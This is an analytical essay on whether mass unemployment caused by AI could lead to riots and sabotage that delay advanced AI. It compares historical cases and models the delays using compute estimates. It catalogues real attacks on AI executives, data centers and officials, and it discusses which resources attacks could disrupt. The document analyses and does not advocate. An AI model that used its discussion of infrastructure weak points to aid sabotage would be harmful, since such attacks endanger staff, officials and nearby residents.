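According to the 2023 essay about a revolt, unemployment as low as 15% has set off severe unrest. The table compares that claim with the historical cases. The Depression figures are from Macmillan, except the one for the United States, because Macmillan's figure of 33% is higher than most estimates.

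| Place and time | Joblessness | Unrest | Did the state keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural England, 1830–32 | About 13% in winter | More than 3,000 riots | Yes |
| Marienthal, 1931–32 | Three-quarters of families on relief | A few destroyed posters | Yes |
| Britain, 1930–35 | Over 18% | Hunger marches | Yes |
| United States, 1933 | About 25% | Marches, looting, small riots | Yes |
| Germany, 1932 | 25% | Street fighting, then dictatorship | Yes, but democracy fell |
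| Australia, 1932 | 32% | Fights over evictions | Yes |

Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment in England at 7.6% where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. But their summary statistics give an average of 12.8% for the winter of 1834, so the smaller numbers are probably increases over the summer rate. Either way, unemployment was below 15%, and the places with machines differed from the others by only about two percentage points.

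The unemployment rate alone is a poor guide to how violent people will become. Severe unrest has occurred at rates near or below 15%, while much higher rates have coincided with only marches and small riots, or almost no unrest.

A reader of the essay objected that masses of people rarely get worked up about the same thing, and that nuclear weapons, climate change and internet surveillance had not caused a revolt. The author replied that none of those had directly harmed the finances of hundreds of millions of people at once. The Depression did harm people's finances on roughly that scale, yet most of the American jobless stayed out of any organised movement. But the Swing rioters did much of their damage without a national organisation, as labourers in one parish heard about riots nearby and attacked the machines in their own. A revolt against AI could spread in the same way, with people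 in each town fighting a local data center or employer.

At 15% unemployment, about 26 million people in the United States would be out of work. If they joined protest groups at the 1933 rate, roughly 170,000 would be active members. That would be enough for large demonstrations, and even a small violent fraction could carry out a great deal of sabotage, but the country has far more police officers than that. Some riots and sabotage seem likely, particularly if the job losses are sudden. A breakdown of order seems unlikely, because the governments in the table kept control through similar or higher unemployment.

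### Money and someone to blame

Cuts in government support may cause more unrest than a bad economy does. In the European data, Ponticelli and Voth found fewer than 1.4 incidents of unrest a year when governments raised spending, 2.7 when they cut it by more than 3% of GDP, and around four when they cut it by 5% or more. For a country of ten million people whose economy was shrinking by 2%, increasing the cuts from 1% to 10% of GDP raised the predicted number of incidents from about 0.1 to 0.7 a year. If the cuts stayed at 1% and the economy shrank by 10% instead, the number rose only to about 0.3.

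A poor economy could force governments to cut spending and also anger people for other reasons. To separate these effects, the researchers looked at cuts that governments seemed to have copied from neighbouring countries, and still found more unrest. In data from after 1970, the result also held when they accounted for changes in unemployment. Most of the extra incidents were demonstrations, strikes and riots, and the link appeared only in democracies. Mass unemployment could lead to such cuts, because tax revenue from wages would fall while more people claimed benefits. A government that could tax the profits of AI companies would have less need to cut spending.

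Protesters have often wanted relief more than revolution. After the crash of 1873, unemployed people in Chicago stormed the offices of the city's main relief charity, which then helped about 10,000 of them over the following year. Piven and Cloward, in *The unemployed workers' movement*, contrast this with Coxey's army, a march on Washington two decades later that won nothing.

Money doesn't remove all the anger that mass unemployment causes. *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (Charles London, 2026), an essay written in a day from published research, compares two modern cases. The share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell by a third from 1990 to 2007, partly because of Chinese imports. The worst-hit places had more deaths from drug overdoses, fewer marriages, and a swing towards conservative Republicans. In East Germany, the share of working-age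 people with jobs fell from 83% in 1990 to 65% in 1999, but West Germany had sent more than €1.2 trillion in support by 2004. Mortality fell, and typical disposable income stabilised at 85% of the western level. East Germans who had lost their jobs still trusted politics less up to 30 years later.

This supports the 2023 author's view that cash would not make people content, but gives much less support to the prediction of a revolt. In both countries people expressed their anger mostly through votes. There was some violence in East Germany, but it did not always hit those responsible for the job losses. In 1992 a mob in Rostock set fire to housing for Vietnamese workers. The year before, an assassin had killed the head of the agency privatising East German companies, but the agency carried on.

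People who lose work to AI might also blame someone else. During the Depression, Americans accused Mexican Americans of stealing jobs. A threshing machine was an easier target because it stood in a local barn and labourers could see that it had taken their winter work. AI has well-known executives and large data centers, which is one reason to expect more direct attacks. A 20-year-old has already firebombed Sam Altman's home. But a worker whose employer stops hiring may never know whether the cause was AI, high interest rates or poor management.

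Grievances other than unemployment could add to the anger. In *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode Into Violence?*, Wilkins quotes the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who argues that AI is creating conditions historically associated with political violence. The complaints include data centers that towns never agreed to, constant surveillance and government handouts to technology companies, all of which can also anger people who have jobs.

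### Professionals with no way back

The main argument that AI will be different is that displaced workers will have no other jobs to move to. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, writes that industrial machines took over physical tasks and let people move into work that needed more intelligence. AI competes for that work too, so there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder". The Swing evidence makes this worrying, because labourers were much more likely to riot over machines when they had no factory town nearby, and moving would not help workers if AI took jobs in every city at once.

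Permanent unemployment could also make protest movements stronger. American organisers in the 1930s kept losing their best people to new jobs, which wouldn't happen in a movement of permanently jobless professionals. But people without hope don't necessarily revolt. In Marienthal, residents at first expected the factory to reopen. By the time the psychologists arrived, hardly anyone still believed it would, and most had become resigned. This weakens the 2023 author's explanation that people stayed calm in the 1930s because they expected jobs to return.

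People may react more strongly before they lose hope. When France and Italy announced large spending cuts in the mid-1990s, protests peaked around the announcements, before most of the cuts could take effect. But Ponticelli and Voth found no link between unrest and how the economy performed the following year. People seem more willing to protest against an announced decision than against a general decline that may be coming. A government plan to replace half its clerks with AI might therefore cause more unrest than a forecast that AI would replace half of all clerks.

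London suggests that professionals have more political influence than factory workers and would feel a greater loss of status. They also tend to have savings, homes and clean records, which give them reasons to avoid arrest, at least until their savings run out. Lawyers and civil servants would probably try lawsuits and elections before violence. Skilled workers can turn to sabotage, as the Luddites did, but the studies of Marienthal and the Swing riots followed factory workers and farm labourers, so they are weak evidence about what unemployed professionals would do.

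The speed of job losses is also uncertain. Caprettini and Voth think the Swing riots were so severe because jobs were lost quickly and the losses were concentrated in particular regions. They note that violence over technological unemployment has otherwise been rare. The economist David Autor, whose research London uses, has warned against comparing AI with the Chinese import shock because he expects AI to disrupt work more slowly. London thinks recent progress in AI suggests the disruption will be faster.

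Governments might also become less willing to support the jobless. Carvalho argues that rich countries built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions, at a time when employers needed workers and states needed soldiers. If AI and robots could replace both, elites would have less reason to keep paying for welfare. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. It could remove the support that helped keep order in earlier slumps, although advanced AI would probably already exist by then.

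## How disorder could take resources away from AI development

Riots and sabotage could spread without bringing down any government. Disorder on that scale would delay advanced AI only if it deprived developers of something they need, such as money, chips, staff or electricity, and they couldn't replace it quickly. Even then, the delay might be much shorter than the unrest.

### Calculating a delay

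Suppose unrest lasts T years, and during that time a developer works at a fraction r of its normal pace. It completes rT years' worth of normal work, so it falls T(1 − r) years behind. For example, if unrest lasts two years and halves the developer's pace, the delay is one year.

The formula works only if the unrest ends before the developer finishes. A developer with six months of work left would finish after a year at half pace, so the delay would be six months even if the unrest lasted a decade.

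Disorder would prevent advanced AI only if it slowed development to near zero permanently. At a tenth of the normal pace, three years of work would take 30 years. For that work to take a century, disorder would have to hold every developer in the world to 3% of its normal pace throughout.

### How much slower progress would be

Estimates of how AI progress depends on compute give a rough idea of r. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, assumes, without measuring it, that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. On that assumption, a developer that lost half its research compute would work at 71% of its normal pace, and one that lost three-quarters would work at half. It would have to lose 99% to slow to a tenth.

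*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses data on past progress in METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. In the paper's model the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, AI would improve half as fast. If the developer kept hiring at its usual rate, progress would slow by about 45% instead of 50%. Either way r is about 0.5, even though the developer keeps all its existing chips and only adds new ones more slowly.

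They then applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 spending forecast, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028 even without unrest. The slowdown would delay AI completing month-long tasks half of the time from 2029, on the earlier trend, to 2033. It would delay 80% reliability on those tasks by seven years.

The forecast is mainly an illustration, and the researchers checked their theory against only two families of models. The forecast also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress, which rules out rapid self-improvement by AI. That assumption looks weaker now that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research.

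*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that r could be closer to 1. It catalogues past improvements in AI algorithms and works out how many of them researchers could still have discovered under a limit on compute. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The limits that might slow it are between a hundredth and a tenth of the compute developers used to train leading models in 2025. But developers also need chips to train models with the improved algorithms, so a limit on compute would slow AI development as a whole more than the search for algorithms.

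If disorder took away up to three-quarters of developers' research compute, or halved the growth of that compute, r might therefore be between about 0.5 and nearly 1. Two years of such disorder would delay advanced AI by up to a year.

A developer could also make up some of the lost time afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates what happens if research stops while the developer's compute keeps growing. Suppose advanced AI is two years away and research capacity doubles every year, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes. If all research stopped for the first year but new chips kept arriving, the developer would restart with twice the capacity and finish about four months late. If the chips stopped arriving too, the delay would be the full year. Unrest that kept researchers at home but didn't interrupt the supply of chips would therefore delay advanced AI by much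 less time than the unrest lasted.

### Government money and attention

American developers rely mainly on private money, so the US government could not stop them by cutting research grants. But they still need permits, grid connections, courts that enforce contracts, and police. A state-run AI programme depends more directly on the public budget.

Mass unemployment would greatly strain that budget. At 15% unemployment, about 26 million Americans would be jobless. Paying each of them $2,000 a month, the middle figure in the 2023 essay about a revolt, would cost $624 billion a year. For comparison, the five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026).

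Governments would fund the support payments, while private investors fund the data centers, so spending on one doesn't automatically reduce spending on the other. The two would compete for money if the government taxed developers to pay for support, or if it borrowed so much that interest rates rose and data centers became more expensive to finance. A tax on profits would take little from a developer that spent everything it earned on research. A tax on chips or on sales of AI services would be harder to avoid.

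Officials who are busy with riots also have less time to approve construction. This would hurt developers waiting to build data centers more than those already running them. But officials would also have less time to regulate AI, which could speed up some projects. A government might still prioritize AI during the unrest. The US Department of Justice has argued that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is "vital" to national security efforts, according to Tech Policy Press.

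### Private investment

Unrest could more plausibly delay AI by reducing investment, because developers are spending far more than they earn. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to spending about six times the money it has. If investors lost confidence, it would have to cut those plans.

Personal AI subscriptions would probably fall as people lost their jobs. Sales to businesses could rise or fall, since companies in a recession have less money but more reason to automate.

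A fall in sales might even speed up research at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. If a developer had 60,000 chips serving customers and 40,000 doing capability research, a one-third fall in demand would free 20,000 chips. Moving them to capability research would speed it up by about 22% under the square-root rule. The gain would not last if the developer could no longer afford new chips. A developer short of chips could also take them from safety research, which would shorten the delay and make the resulting AI more dangerous.

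Investors might also leave because a data center takes years to pay for itself, and riots would increase the risk that it never does. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that "social risk" threatened about $130 billion of investment in US data centers by mid-August 2026. From March to June 2025, opposition stopped or held up projects worth roughly $98 billion, by the count of Data Center Watch, a research group. Most opposition to data centers is peaceful, so these figures probably reflect peaceful opposition far more than violence. They also don't show how much computing power developers lost, since a company can build a delayed project later or somewhere else.

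If investors stopped increasing their spending, compute would still grow, because a dollar buys more computing each year. Whitfill and colleagues account for this and still forecast delays of several years. Nervous investors could therefore delay AI more than rioters could, but only if the investors stayed away for years and nobody replaced them. Developers would seek funding from governments and investors in calmer countries.

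### Attacks on people and sites

AI developers need staff who feel safe enough to come to work and police who respond when someone attacks a building. People have already attacked AI companies and the officials who approve data centers, even though US unemployment is only about 4%. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) includes a timeline of attacks up to May 2026. The attackers were mostly lone individuals and small cells who chose similar targets with little coordination.

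More attacks followed. In June someone damaged a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center, and prosecutors have charged a 23-year-old man (Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). In September about ten people vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and an AI company's building.

| Date | Target | Motive | Reported harm | Source |
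|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Construction site of an AI campus in Meudon, France | Surveillance and the war in Gaza | Fire at the site | Lubrano |
| January 2026 | Berlin's electricity supply | Fossil fuels and the power that AI uses | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power | Lubrano |
| April 2026 | Home of an Indianapolis councillor | A planned data center | Gunshot damage | Lubrano |
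| April 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Fear that AI will cause human extinction | Property damage | Lubrano |
| June 2026 | Substation in Mesa, Arizona | Unknown | Damage to the substation | Rossmann |
| September 2026 | Mila and an AI company in Montreal | Opposition to AI | Broken windows and graffiti | Wilkins |

None of these attacks is known to have delayed the training of an AI model. The attack on Altman came closest to harming the head of a leading developer. The U.S. Attorney's Office (2026), in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, alleges that a 20-year-old travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill him. After attacking Altman's home, the man went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. He carried a document calling for AI executives and investors to be killed. Police arrested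 him the same day, and he has pleaded not guilty. Barr (2026), in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, reports that gunfire struck Altman's home days after the attack.

Other companies have received threats too. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a man who entered Anthropic's lobby in April and told a guard that someone was going to kill one of its top executives. Police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and executives across the industry are reconsidering their security. Hiring guards costs very little compared with building data centers.

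Local officials have less protection than company executives, and the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to turn toward them as companies improve their executives' security. In May 2026 the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned because of death threats over a data center for Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle's building program. The township board had voted against rezoning farmland for the project, but construction went ahead after a settlement, and the threats did not stop it.

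Elsewhere the threats come from opponents of a project. Early in 2026, police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man for threatening to shoot a data center company's employees (Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?*). After the Indianapolis shooting, most comments in one anti-data-center Facebook group endorsed it. Such sympathy could make people less willing to inform on saboteurs. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, which studies extremism, told Heatmap that she expected more sabotage but not a huge increase in violence against people.

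Most conflict over data centers is much milder, and none of the following cases comes close to the scale of the Swing riots. Most of the people counted in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* had acted peacefully, according to Morales (2026). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes arrests of residents at public meetings and threats to officials. In the Netherlands, police arrested hundreds of people at a single protest that turned violent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*.

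### What attackers want

None of the attackers in the table is known to have acted over a lost job. The attacks show that some people will use violence against AI even without mass unemployment, but they are weak evidence of how many more would do so if it happened.

In 2025, demonstrators in Nepal protesting inequality, corruption and unemployment set fire to a data center in Kathmandu, disrupting internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025). The case shows that a crowd with broad economic grievances can attack computing infrastructure, although the building was not an AI data center and nobody was training advanced AI in Nepal. The Soufan Center also found that calls to destroy data centers before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in online discussions opposing the centers.

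Attackers' motives may affect how long the violence lasts. Security researcher Russell Lundberg argues in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that anger over lost work has a natural limit, because the attacker wants something specific that someone could grant. A person who believes AI will kill everyone might keep attacking whatever concessions were made. Lundberg expects the violence to be local and disorganised at first. The greater danger would develop slowly, if an organised movement took up scattered grievances and sustained them for years. Without such a movement, attacks might be too brief or too rare to slow developers for long.

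### Protection and replaceable researchers

Riots across a city would leave police less time to protect AI companies. But a developer has far fewer sites to defend than a city has shops and homes, and it could hire private guards. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) reports that the FBI and Homeland Security had already warned in internal documents that wide adoption of AI could contribute to unrest and violence against the technology sector. After the attack on Altman, an FBI official promised that crimes against technology companies would meet "the full force of law enforcement".

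One reader of the 2023 essay expected the government to go much further and use the wealth AI created to hire so many police that riots would hardly matter. The same reader thought automated guns could keep crowds away from data centers. These defenses depend on AI producing that wealth before the unrest begins, and on the government being willing to use lethal machines against its own citizens. Ordinary guards and police are a more realistic defense in the next few years.

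If protection failed, staff might quit. Whitfill and colleagues include labour in one version of their model, where researchers get about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute gets the other third. With those weights, a developer that lost half its researchers would have about 63% of its normal combined research effort. The world as a whole would lose that effort only if the researchers left the field instead of joining a rival or working from somewhere safer. AI research is mostly computer work, so many of them could move.

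The reader also argued that AI would eventually design better AI than people could, making the researchers replaceable. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026 suggests this could happen soon. Frightening researchers away would then cause much less delay, though developers would still need people to build and maintain data centers.

### Chips, power and equipment

Developers need a steady supply of new chips, as well as buildings, electricity and cooling equipment. Riots could destroy some of these and keep builders or deliveries from reaching a site.

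In the best-documented interruption, a 2024 attack by the Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, stopped production at Tesla's car factory in Grünheide, Germany, for several days. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. The network also claimed responsibility for the Berlin power cut in January 2026. Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks by the group since 2011, or roughly one a year. If each attack stopped all of a developer's research for a week, it would take about 50 attacks to delay that developer by a year.

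The essay's reader doubted that a mob could seriously disrupt data centers, arguing that most are in states with few people and that companies keep at least three copies of every file. Copies protect a trained model, but not the chips it runs on. Distance helps against crowds from big cities, but people live near rural data centers too, and some of the angriest disputes have been in small towns.

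Spreading chips across many sites limits the loss from any one attack. Suppose a developer has ten equally sized data centers and rioters destroy one. The developer keeps 90% of its compute, and under the square-root rule it works at 95% of its normal pace. If its compute doubles every six months, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, new chips make up the loss in about a month. If rioters destroy five, the developer works at 71% of its normal pace, and replacing the chips takes six months of normal growth.

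Those recovery times depend on suppliers continuing to deliver and builders continuing to work. Mass unemployment would probably make builders easier to hire, since some people who lost their jobs would take construction work. A shortage of chips or electrical equipment would be harder to overcome, especially if unrest spread to the countries that make them. Until supplies recovered, a developer could move work between sites, rent compute from another company, or reduce service to customers. None of these would help much if order broke down, because deliveries and electricity might fail over a large area.

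### Developers in calmer places

Advanced AI arrives when the first developer finishes, so unrest that delays one developer may delay advanced AI by less, or not at all. Suppose the leading developer is two years away and unrest delays it by three years. If a rival unaffected by the unrest is 2.7 years away, advanced AI arrives in 2.7 years, a delay of only 0.7 years.

The rival might even speed up. It could hire researchers who fled the unrest, attract the investors who left, and buy chips that the leader could no longer install. If this let the rival build advanced AI six months sooner, the unrest would delay its arrival by little more than two months. Export controls might keep the chips out of some countries, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that US controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

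Unrest could also reach the rival. Companies in many countries can buy the same AI systems, so large job losses in one rich country might soon appear in others. If unrest cost the rival one year, it would finish in 3.7 years, and advanced AI would be delayed by 1.7 years. A full three-year delay would require disorder to slow every developer that could otherwise finish within five years, including those in countries with generous support for the jobless or governments that suppress protest.

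## What happened to research programmes during past upheavals

The delays calculated so far depend on guesses about how much money, staff and equipment developers would lose. Past upheavals give some evidence about such losses. China built a hydrogen bomb during the Cultural Revolution, and American companies hired more researchers during the Great Depression, but Russian science lost most of its funding after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

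### China's hydrogen bomb

In May 1966 Mao Zedong began the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies of communism. Young militants known as Red Guards attacked teachers and officials, seized trains and fought each other. Universities stopped admitting students that year, and the national entrance examination did not return until 1977. Many civilian scientists lost years of work to political meetings, persecution or forced farm labour.

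Yet on 17 June 1967 a Chinese aircraft dropped a hydrogen bomb with the force of 3.3 million tons of TNT. China had tested its first atomic bomb, which gets its energy from splitting atoms, only 32 months earlier. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. None of the other four early nuclear powers moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb so quickly, according to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024). Time reported that the government called the test "a splendid achievement of the Great Proletarian Cultural Revolution".

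The physicists had solved the hardest problem before the Cultural Revolution began. In late 1965, more than 50 researchers spent nearly 100 days in Shanghai, working on a computer in shifts around the clock. They had orders to improve an existing design, which surrounded an atomic bomb with layers of fusion fuel, but this design could not keep a fusion reaction going. Then a programmer accidentally entered 20 times too much fuel, and the computer predicted a huge explosion. The group realised from this mistake that the fuel had to be much denser. The physicist Yu Min worked out how to use the energy of an atomic bomb to compress a separate mass of fuel.

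That December a deputy minister, Liu Xiyao, made Yu's design the main goal and kept the old one as a backup. Yu later said this quick decision had kept the Cultural Revolution from delaying the programme.

Most of the remaining work was engineering, and the turmoil slowed it. Work on a smaller test device fell behind schedule, and the team settled the final plan only in November 1966. But the device exploded successfully on 28 December, within the period set a year earlier. The full-size bomb needed few changes. When a senior scientist predicted that France might test a hydrogen bomb in 1967, the Chinese team brought its test forward from October to July, then finished two weeks early. Zhang writes that the race with France also eased tensions among the theorists by giving them a common goal.

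The ministry in charge had originally aimed for 1968, but according to a book extract published by ThePrint, top leaders had been planning a 1967 test since shortly after the first atomic bomb. By either account, the Cultural Revolution caused little or no overall delay.

China's nuclear weapons programme had powerful protectors. *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki, 2015) describes how officials in Qinghai province, where China stored its warheads, feared in 1966 that Red Guards would seize the train meant to carry the warheads to the test site. The officials telephoned the premier, Zhou Enlai, and begged for help. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who ran the programme, asked Zhou to ban political posters and mass protests throughout the nuclear complex, as well as struggle sessions, in which crowds denounced and often beat their victims.

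China's nuclear weapons programme had been a priority for years. Guidelines from July 1958, quoted in The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, ranked it above every other project for the country's reconstruction. The programme was also easier to protect than a university system, because the essential work took place at a few sites, some of them very remote.

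Historians disagree about how well this protection worked. A Stimson Center summary of research by the China specialist Mark Stokes said that China "nearly lost control of its nuclear arsenal". Kulacki rejects a claim that Red Guards launched a nuclear-armed missile in October 1966, pointing out that Zhou had chaired the meeting that approved the test in March. But he also warns that the Chinese histories are state-authorised and rely on closed archives. Their writers had reasons to make the leadership look in control.

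Protection had limits. In June 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, one of China's leading experts on missile materials.

### Russian science after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian scientists lost the state that had paid for almost all their work, though mobs did not overrun their institutes. In the late 1980s, about 97% of the support for science came from the central budget, according to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). The new government, which had an economy to rebuild, treated science as a luxury.

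| Year | Spending on civilian science, % of gross national product | Research staff, % of 1990 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.03 | 86.3 |
| 1992 | 0.54 | 78.9 |
| 1995 | 0.36 | 54.6 |
| 1998 | 0.28 | 44.0 |
| 1999 | 0.32 | 44.9 |

Spending fell even faster than these percentages suggest because the economy was shrinking too. Dezhina and Graham estimate that federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold from its 1990 level, and spending from all sources about threefold. A year later, Graham wrote in *Science in the New Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the science budget fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999.

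Researchers held protest meetings, but the government was far more worried about striking miners and discontent in the army. Industry ordered less research, and heating and electricity became much more expensive. To keep paying salaries, institutes almost stopped buying equipment. Even so, wages in science ranked tenth among 11 branches of the economy, and many researchers took second jobs.

Estimates of how many researchers left Russia from 1993 to 1996 range from about 7,000 to 30,000–40,000. The science ministry counted about 2,000 permanent departures a year from 1991 to 1996. But emigration was only a small part of the loss. By one estimate, for every scientist who went abroad, ten left science for other work in Russia.

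Scientists who moved abroad did not always stay in research either. About 70% of those who left around 1990, many of them already famous, continued their scientific careers, compared with only 20 to 40% of those who left in 1992 and 1993. Leading AI researchers who moved abroad would probably continue their work too, since rivals already compete to hire them. Less well-known staff might find it harder.

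Foreign money prevented a worse collapse. A former head of Russia's main science foundation estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of the country's basic research in 1995. The financier George Soros alone gave more than $130 million between 1993 and 1996. One Soros programme used a formula to decide eligibility and gave grants to more than 28,000 scientists. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed out. The grants more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the cutoff published, and made them more likely to stay in science.

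Military research, which had made up about three-quarters of all Soviet research and development, quickly lost support as the government demilitarised. Russia abandoned Buran, a reusable spacecraft that had flown only once. But it kept its nuclear arsenal and continued developing the Topol-M, a land-based nuclear missile that first flew in 1994 and entered service a few years later.

Nuclear weapons were still a high priority for the Russian government, but it often could not pay the people who designed them. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories, killed himself after staff there had gone months without pay.

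Even this collapse did not end Russian science. The government stabilised its science budget in 1999 and then began to increase it slightly. By 2003 the scientific establishment was less than half its Soviet size, but the worst was probably over.

### American research in the Depression

The Depression is the closest of these cases to the argument about AI because it combined mass unemployment with research that depended on private money. Industrial research had grown quickly by 1940, even though unemployment was still above 14%.

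Field (2026) reports in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* that the number of people working in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Research staff more than quadrupled in 13 years, most of them years of mass unemployment. Companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, up from 66 a year between 1919 and 1928. Industry's spending on research more than doubled during the 1930s, after adjusting for prices. DuPont developed nylon, and Philo Farnsworth, an inventor funded by venture capital, worked on television.

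*The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) argues that no comparable period in American history saw faster technological progress than 1929 to 1941. The main evidence is total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In the private economy outside farming, it grew by 2.31% a year over those years, compared with 2.02% in the 1920s.

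Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute this ranking. Field does not fully account for workers becoming better educated, and so credits technology with some of the benefits of schooling. After correcting for this and improving the data in other ways, Bakker and colleagues estimate growth of 1.86% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.98% from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21% from 1960 to 1973. But 1.86% is still rapid for a country in a depression.

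Productivity growth is an indirect measure of research. Field attributes some of it to new roads and bridges, and some to factories still switching to electric motors. *Believe it or not! The 1930s was a technologically progressive decade*, which measures technological change using the Library of Congress catalogue, found a more uneven pattern, in which its indicators slowed in the early 1930s and then accelerated sharply after 1934. The Depression may therefore have delayed some technologies by a few years.

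People who relied on outside finance did much worse than large companies. *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression* (Mitchener and Richardson) attributes about a third of the fall in bank lending from 1929 to 1932 to cuts by surviving banks that had lost deposits during panics. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compares patents in areas that the crisis hit more and less severely. In the worst-hit areas, independent inventors patented much less, mainly because they had lost access to finance, and the decline lasted. Large firms became more innovative, particularly through young and inexperienced inventors.

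During the Great Depression, companies near troubled banks also produced fewer and less important patents, according to Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas's *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (2014). The effect was strongest in industries that needed a lot of capital. Technological progress continued nationally because many research-intensive firms were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

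### What AI developers have in common with each case

| | China, 1966–67 | Russia, 1992–99 | United States, 1929–41 | Leading AI developers today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State priority | Very high | Low for civilian science, higher for nuclear weapons | Low for most industrial research | High and rising in some countries |
| Source of money | The state | The state, then partly foreign donors | Company earnings, banks and investors | Company earnings and investors |
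| People and sites to protect | A small core of scientists and a few sites | Hundreds of institutes | Nearly 28,000 researchers by 1940, in many laboratories | Thousands of staff and many data centers |
| Type of disorder | Political turmoil | Fiscal collapse | Bank failures and mass unemployment | Unknown |
| Result | Little or no delay | Research staff fell by more than half | Research staff more than quadrupled | |

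Political turmoil did less damage to research than a loss of funding. Zhou could keep protesters out of a laboratory with an order, as long as soldiers and officials obeyed, but the Russian government lacked the money to pay its scientists. AI developers might therefore lose little time if mass unemployment led to riots but investors kept funding them. A long financial crisis would be a greater threat to them, even without unrest.

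The danger to each developer would depend on how it is funded. Google can pay for research out of its advertising revenue, much as DuPont could rely on its own sales. Anthropic's spending commitments far exceed its cash, so its position is closer to that of the independent inventors, although it is vastly larger and has many paying customers. A crisis might bankrupt some developers and let richer ones hire their staff and buy their chips. After the Depression, large firms did a greater share of American innovation. If the same happened in AI, fewer companies would be left, but advanced AI might arrive only slightly later.

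Nanda and Nicholas's findings are a reason to expect more damage. In the 1930s, some research companies survived because their local banks did. AI developers need enormous amounts of capital to train models, and they draw on many of the same investors and lenders, so a crash in AI investment could hit every developer in a country at once.

If a collapse on the Russian scale left every developer in the world with a third of its usual research compute, each would work at about 58% of its normal pace under the square-root rule. Advanced AI that had been two years away would instead take about three and a half years. Losing staff as well would lengthen the delay. This example is probably too severe for the first few years, because a developer that ran out of money would still have most of its existing chips, unless its creditors took them or it could not pay for electricity.

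AI developers also rely on foreign suppliers, whereas the Chinese bomb programme no longer did. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its promised help in 1959, so the Chinese had already spent years learning to manage alone. They designed the hydrogen bomb without plutonium because they did not expect to have any until 1968. American developers get most of their advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and could not replace them quickly. Using police and soldiers to guard American data centers would not keep those factories running.

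State priority could help American AI developers with security, permits and perhaps emergency funding. But the US government does not run these developers, and they have far more to protect than China's hydrogen bomb programme did. A Chinese state programme to build advanced AI would be more like the hydrogen bomb programme, since the government could pay for it directly and close its sites to outsiders. Export controls on chips would still limit it.

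These comparisons may also make AI developers look safer than they are. Red Guards wanted to purge officials and scientists, but they did not oppose the hydrogen bomb. The American unemployed wanted jobs and relief, and few blamed research laboratories for the Depression. People who had lost their jobs to AI might want to stop the research. Leaders would then have to protect what the crowds were angry about, and they could lose much more support than Zhou did by protecting a secret weapons programme.

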